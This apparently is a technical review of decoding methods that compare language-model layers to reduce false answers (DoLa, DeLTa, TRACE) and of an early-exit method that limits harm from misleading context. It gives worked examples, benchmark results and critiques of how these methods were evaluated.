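| Prompt | Token | Layer P | Last layer | Last layer minus P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Illinois is | Springfield (correct) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
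| | Chicago | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| The capital of France is | Paris (correct) | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| | Marseilles | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

On the first prompt, the model wrongly favors Chicago by 0.5, and the subtraction makes Springfield win by 1.5. On the second, the model correctly favors Paris by 2.0, but Paris already had a large lead at layer P, so the subtraction makes Marseilles win by 1.0. The filter doesn't prevent this error because the final probability of Marseilles is 14% of Paris's. A 20% filter would prevent it, but would also rule out correct answers that trail by 2.0.

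Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, they measured how often a model scores the correct option above all others. Even with the best settings for each model, this share rose for only two, from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia-6.9B. It stayed the same for five models and fell for three, including Qwen2-72B, from 44% to 39%. On a test of news completions, only the original Llama clearly improved, and Pythia got worse.

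The original evaluation also left out the softmax when adding up scores over several tokens, which can favour answers because of their length. Correcting this cut Llama's gain on one TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

The trajectories may explain why the method so often has no effect. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues plotted, right and wrong answers both had very low probabilities in the early layers and started to rise at the same layer. If neither is ahead at layer P, Δ(P) is about zero and the subtraction doesn't change their order. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often picks the earliest layer it is allowed to use, which gives a weak contrast. PruneCD instead compares the full model with a copy that skips eight middle layers but runs the later ones.

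The usual form of DoLa also needs labelled validation data to choose the range of layers, as *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That paper uses attention patterns to select the layer instead.

Counting repairs alone can make such methods look better than they are. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 versions of layer subtraction on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. With a middle layer of Mistral-7B, subtraction repaired 22 errors but spoiled 16 correct answers. Most models in real use get more easy questions right than wrong, so those rates could easily mean a net loss. For Mistral's confident errors, the correct answer typically ranked about 16th before subtraction, too low for a small adjustment to help, and about 20th afterward.

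### DeLTa: continuing the trend

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses more than two layers. It computes each token's logit at the layers from a middle one to the last, fits a straight line to these values by least squares, and extends the line to an imaginary later layer. It then applies the softmax to these predicted logits, with the same filter as in DoLa.

Suppose Springfield's logits at layers 30, 31 and 32 of a 32-layer model are 4.0, 4.8 and 5.2, and Chicago's are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4. Chicago has the higher logit at the last layer. If we fit a straight line to each answer's logits and extend it to an imaginary layer 33, Springfield leads with about 5.9 to Chicago's 5.6. The method assumes that an answer rising fast enough to overtake the leader in this way is more likely to be correct.

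To find out how much the line contributes, He and colleagues also tested the filter alone. Each cell gives the percentages for the unchanged model, the filter alone and DeLTa.

| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1 / 60.7 / 65.4 | 39.1 / 44.1 / 44.1 | 76.9 / 78.1 / 81.2 | 78.7 / 81.6 / 81.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8 / 40.9 / 47.0 | 51.3 / 54.5 / 54.1 | 65.3 / 69.7 / 72.5 | 31.0 / 35.8 / 38.2 |
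| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 / 46.9 / 48.9 | 50.0 / 53.8 / 53.8 | 64.0 / 66.0 / 72.1 | 42.8 / 47.8 / 50.1 |

On trivia questions and a second set of factual questions, the filter alone does as well as DeLTa or slightly better, so the gain there doesn't come from trajectories. The filter never removes the top token, so it can only change answers if the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Part of the improvement probably comes from no longer sampling very unlikely tokens, which a model that always outputs its top token never picks.

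The line does seem to help with reasoning. It adds about three to six points over the filter on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and about two points for two of the models on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. But DeLTa lowers Mistral's score on TruthfulQA by almost seven points. It also makes Llama-3.1-8B about five times slower, going from 30 to 154 milliseconds per token, while Qwen slows by only 40%.

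### Why no fixed rule can serve every prompt

DoLa and DeLTa both favor the candidate that is gaining. This suits prompts like the Illinois one, where the right answer catches up late, but it is the wrong approach for Ranade's Vestfold question, where the right answer leads early and then fades. If that answer's log-odds fell from +2.0 to −0.5, DoLa would subtract the earlier value from the later one and widen the deficit from 0.5 to 2.5.

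Choosing the early leader would correct the Vestfold answer but would give Chicago for Illinois. It would also select forbidden words, which lead early until later layers suppress them.

A rule that uses only the candidates' curves can't always choose correctly if prompts with the same curves have different right answers. Suppose two prompts have identical curves from the middle layers onward, with candidate A leading B by 2.0 in the middle layers and trailing by 0.5 at the end. If A is right on one prompt and B on the other, any rule that uses only this part of the curves makes the same choice on both and gets one wrong. The rule can still do well on average if one case is much more common in the data, but its success then depends on the mix of prompts. To do better, a method needs some other difference between the curves of the two kinds of prompt, or information beyond the curves.

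### TRACE: choosing a correction for each prompt

Ranade's TRACE (May 2026) tries to recognise which kind of prompt it faces. It needs a list of candidate answers. From their average log-probabilities at every layer, it first measures whether the competition runs along a single axis. After subtracting the candidates' average at each layer, their scores form a vector with one number per candidate. With w(1), w(2) and so on for the amounts of variation along perpendicular directions,

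effective dimension = (w(1) + w(2) + …)² / (w(1)² + w(2)² + …)

This equals 1 if every layer favours the same ordering of the candidates or its exact reverse, and the layers differ only in how strongly they do so. With two candidates, it is always 1.

If the dimension is above 1.0015, TRACE finds the layer with the largest lead relative to its uncertainty and uses that layer's top prediction. It makes this change only if the last layer is quite uncertain and an earlier layer had a much larger lead. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer.

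If the dimension is 1.0015 or less, the correction depends on a ratio that TRACE computes once from the model's weights:

- **Ratio above 1 (nine of the 15 models tested).** TRACE computes a second score, t, that gives more weight to earlier layers for tokens whose support has grown steadily or suddenly. If t separates the top two candidates more clearly than the final score b does, TRACE switches to t when t raises the model's favourite, and to 2b − t when it doesn't.
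- **Ratio of 1 or less (six models).** If the favourite's average log-probability is below −1, TRACE chooses by the scores at layer 0, before the first layer has run.

Ranade tested TRACE with the same settings on 15 models and three datasets, TruthfulQA and two from HaluEval. In one HaluEval dataset, the model chooses between a true and a false answer to a question, and in the other, between a faithful and an unfaithful summary of a document. Accuracy rose in all 45 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 12.3 points overall and 6.7 points on TruthfulQA.

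On summaries, random guessing would score 50%, but 13 of the 15 models start below that, so the original scoring must favour the unfaithful summaries. Gemma-3-1B gains the most, rising from 30.2% to 77.4%, but reversing all its original choices would have given 69.8%. Five models remain below 50% after the correction.

Using layer 0 is a bigger problem. There, the state at each position is only the embedding of one token, so a candidate's score depends on its own tokens and the last token of the prompt, but not on the question or the document. Ranade leaves layer 0 out of the other calculations for a related reason, since the lens mostly decodes the input token there.

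All HaluEval items have two candidates, so for six of the models this fallback is the only correction that can apply. It raises Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy on summaries from 26% to 56%. The final layer's confidence determines when to use the fallback, but the fallback itself can't be recovering a truth that later layers suppressed. The gain probably comes from differences in wording or length between the faithful and unfaithful summaries, and scoring the candidates with the document removed would show how much of it does.

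The TruthfulQA results are better evidence, because 95% of the benchmark's items have an effective dimension above the threshold and so don't use the fallback. On a question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, all 15 models ended up ranking a wrong answer highest. TRACE selected the right answer, that zodiac signs don't correlate with personality, for 12 of them. It chose layers ranging from 3 to 31, so no single layer would have worked for every model. It made no change for two models and switched to another wrong answer for one.

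Choosing the correction for each prompt seems to matter. When Ranade applied the correction meant for several dimensions to every prompt, average accuracy fell by 3.1 points and 25 of the 45 combinations got worse. But these tests used the same 45 combinations as the main results, so a new dataset would be a fairer test of the settings. TRACE took 2.3 times as long as ordinary scoring on average, and it can't yet correct free text because it needs a list of candidates.

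### Stopping before misleading context takes effect

Another approach avoids the late layers instead of reweighting them. Halawi and colleagues had found that false examples do much of their damage after a critical layer. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, stop each prediction at a layer that depends on the prompt, and limit how much harm the context can do on average. For a classification task, the method works as follows:

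1. Run the first half of the layers without stopping, because early layers are often confident in wrong answers.
2. After each later layer, decode the probabilities of the allowed answers.
3. If the top answer's probability reaches a threshold, output that answer and skip the remaining layers.
4. If no layer reaches the threshold, drop the context and answer the question on its own.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of questions with contexts and known answers. For each question, the loss is +1 if the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 if it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 if the answer stays right or stays wrong. A statistical test then selects a threshold that keeps the average loss on new prompts below a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

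The test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier methods set negative losses to zero, which discards all the cases where the context helped. Wynn and colleagues instead add 1 to the loss and divide by 2, and do the same to the limit, so a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.525. This permits lower thresholds and earlier stopping. At a limit of 0.05, their version ran 53% fewer layers on average than the version that sets negative losses to zero.

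For four Llama models, the average loss stayed within the limit on eight classification tasks with mixtures of true and false examples. It also stayed within the limit for T5-Large on questions about passages, some of which contained a plausible wrong answer. The method dropped the passage for 3.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of the others. When it dropped a misleading passage, answering without it was better 71% of the time.

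The guarantee covers only the average over prompts like those in the calibration set. Suppose half the contexts reduce errors by 10 percentage points, while the other half are misleading and increase them by 15. The average loss is then 0.025, which is within a limit of 0.05 even though the misleading contexts do considerable harm. Wynn and colleagues say the method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts.

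A model that ignored every context would also meet the limit, since its loss would be exactly zero. Early exit still lets the model use helpful contexts, so the accuracy it keeps on those matters as much as the guarantee. On most datasets, Wynn and colleagues found thresholds that preserved at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still beat the full model on false ones. On other datasets, protecting against false examples meant giving up more of the benefit of correct ones.
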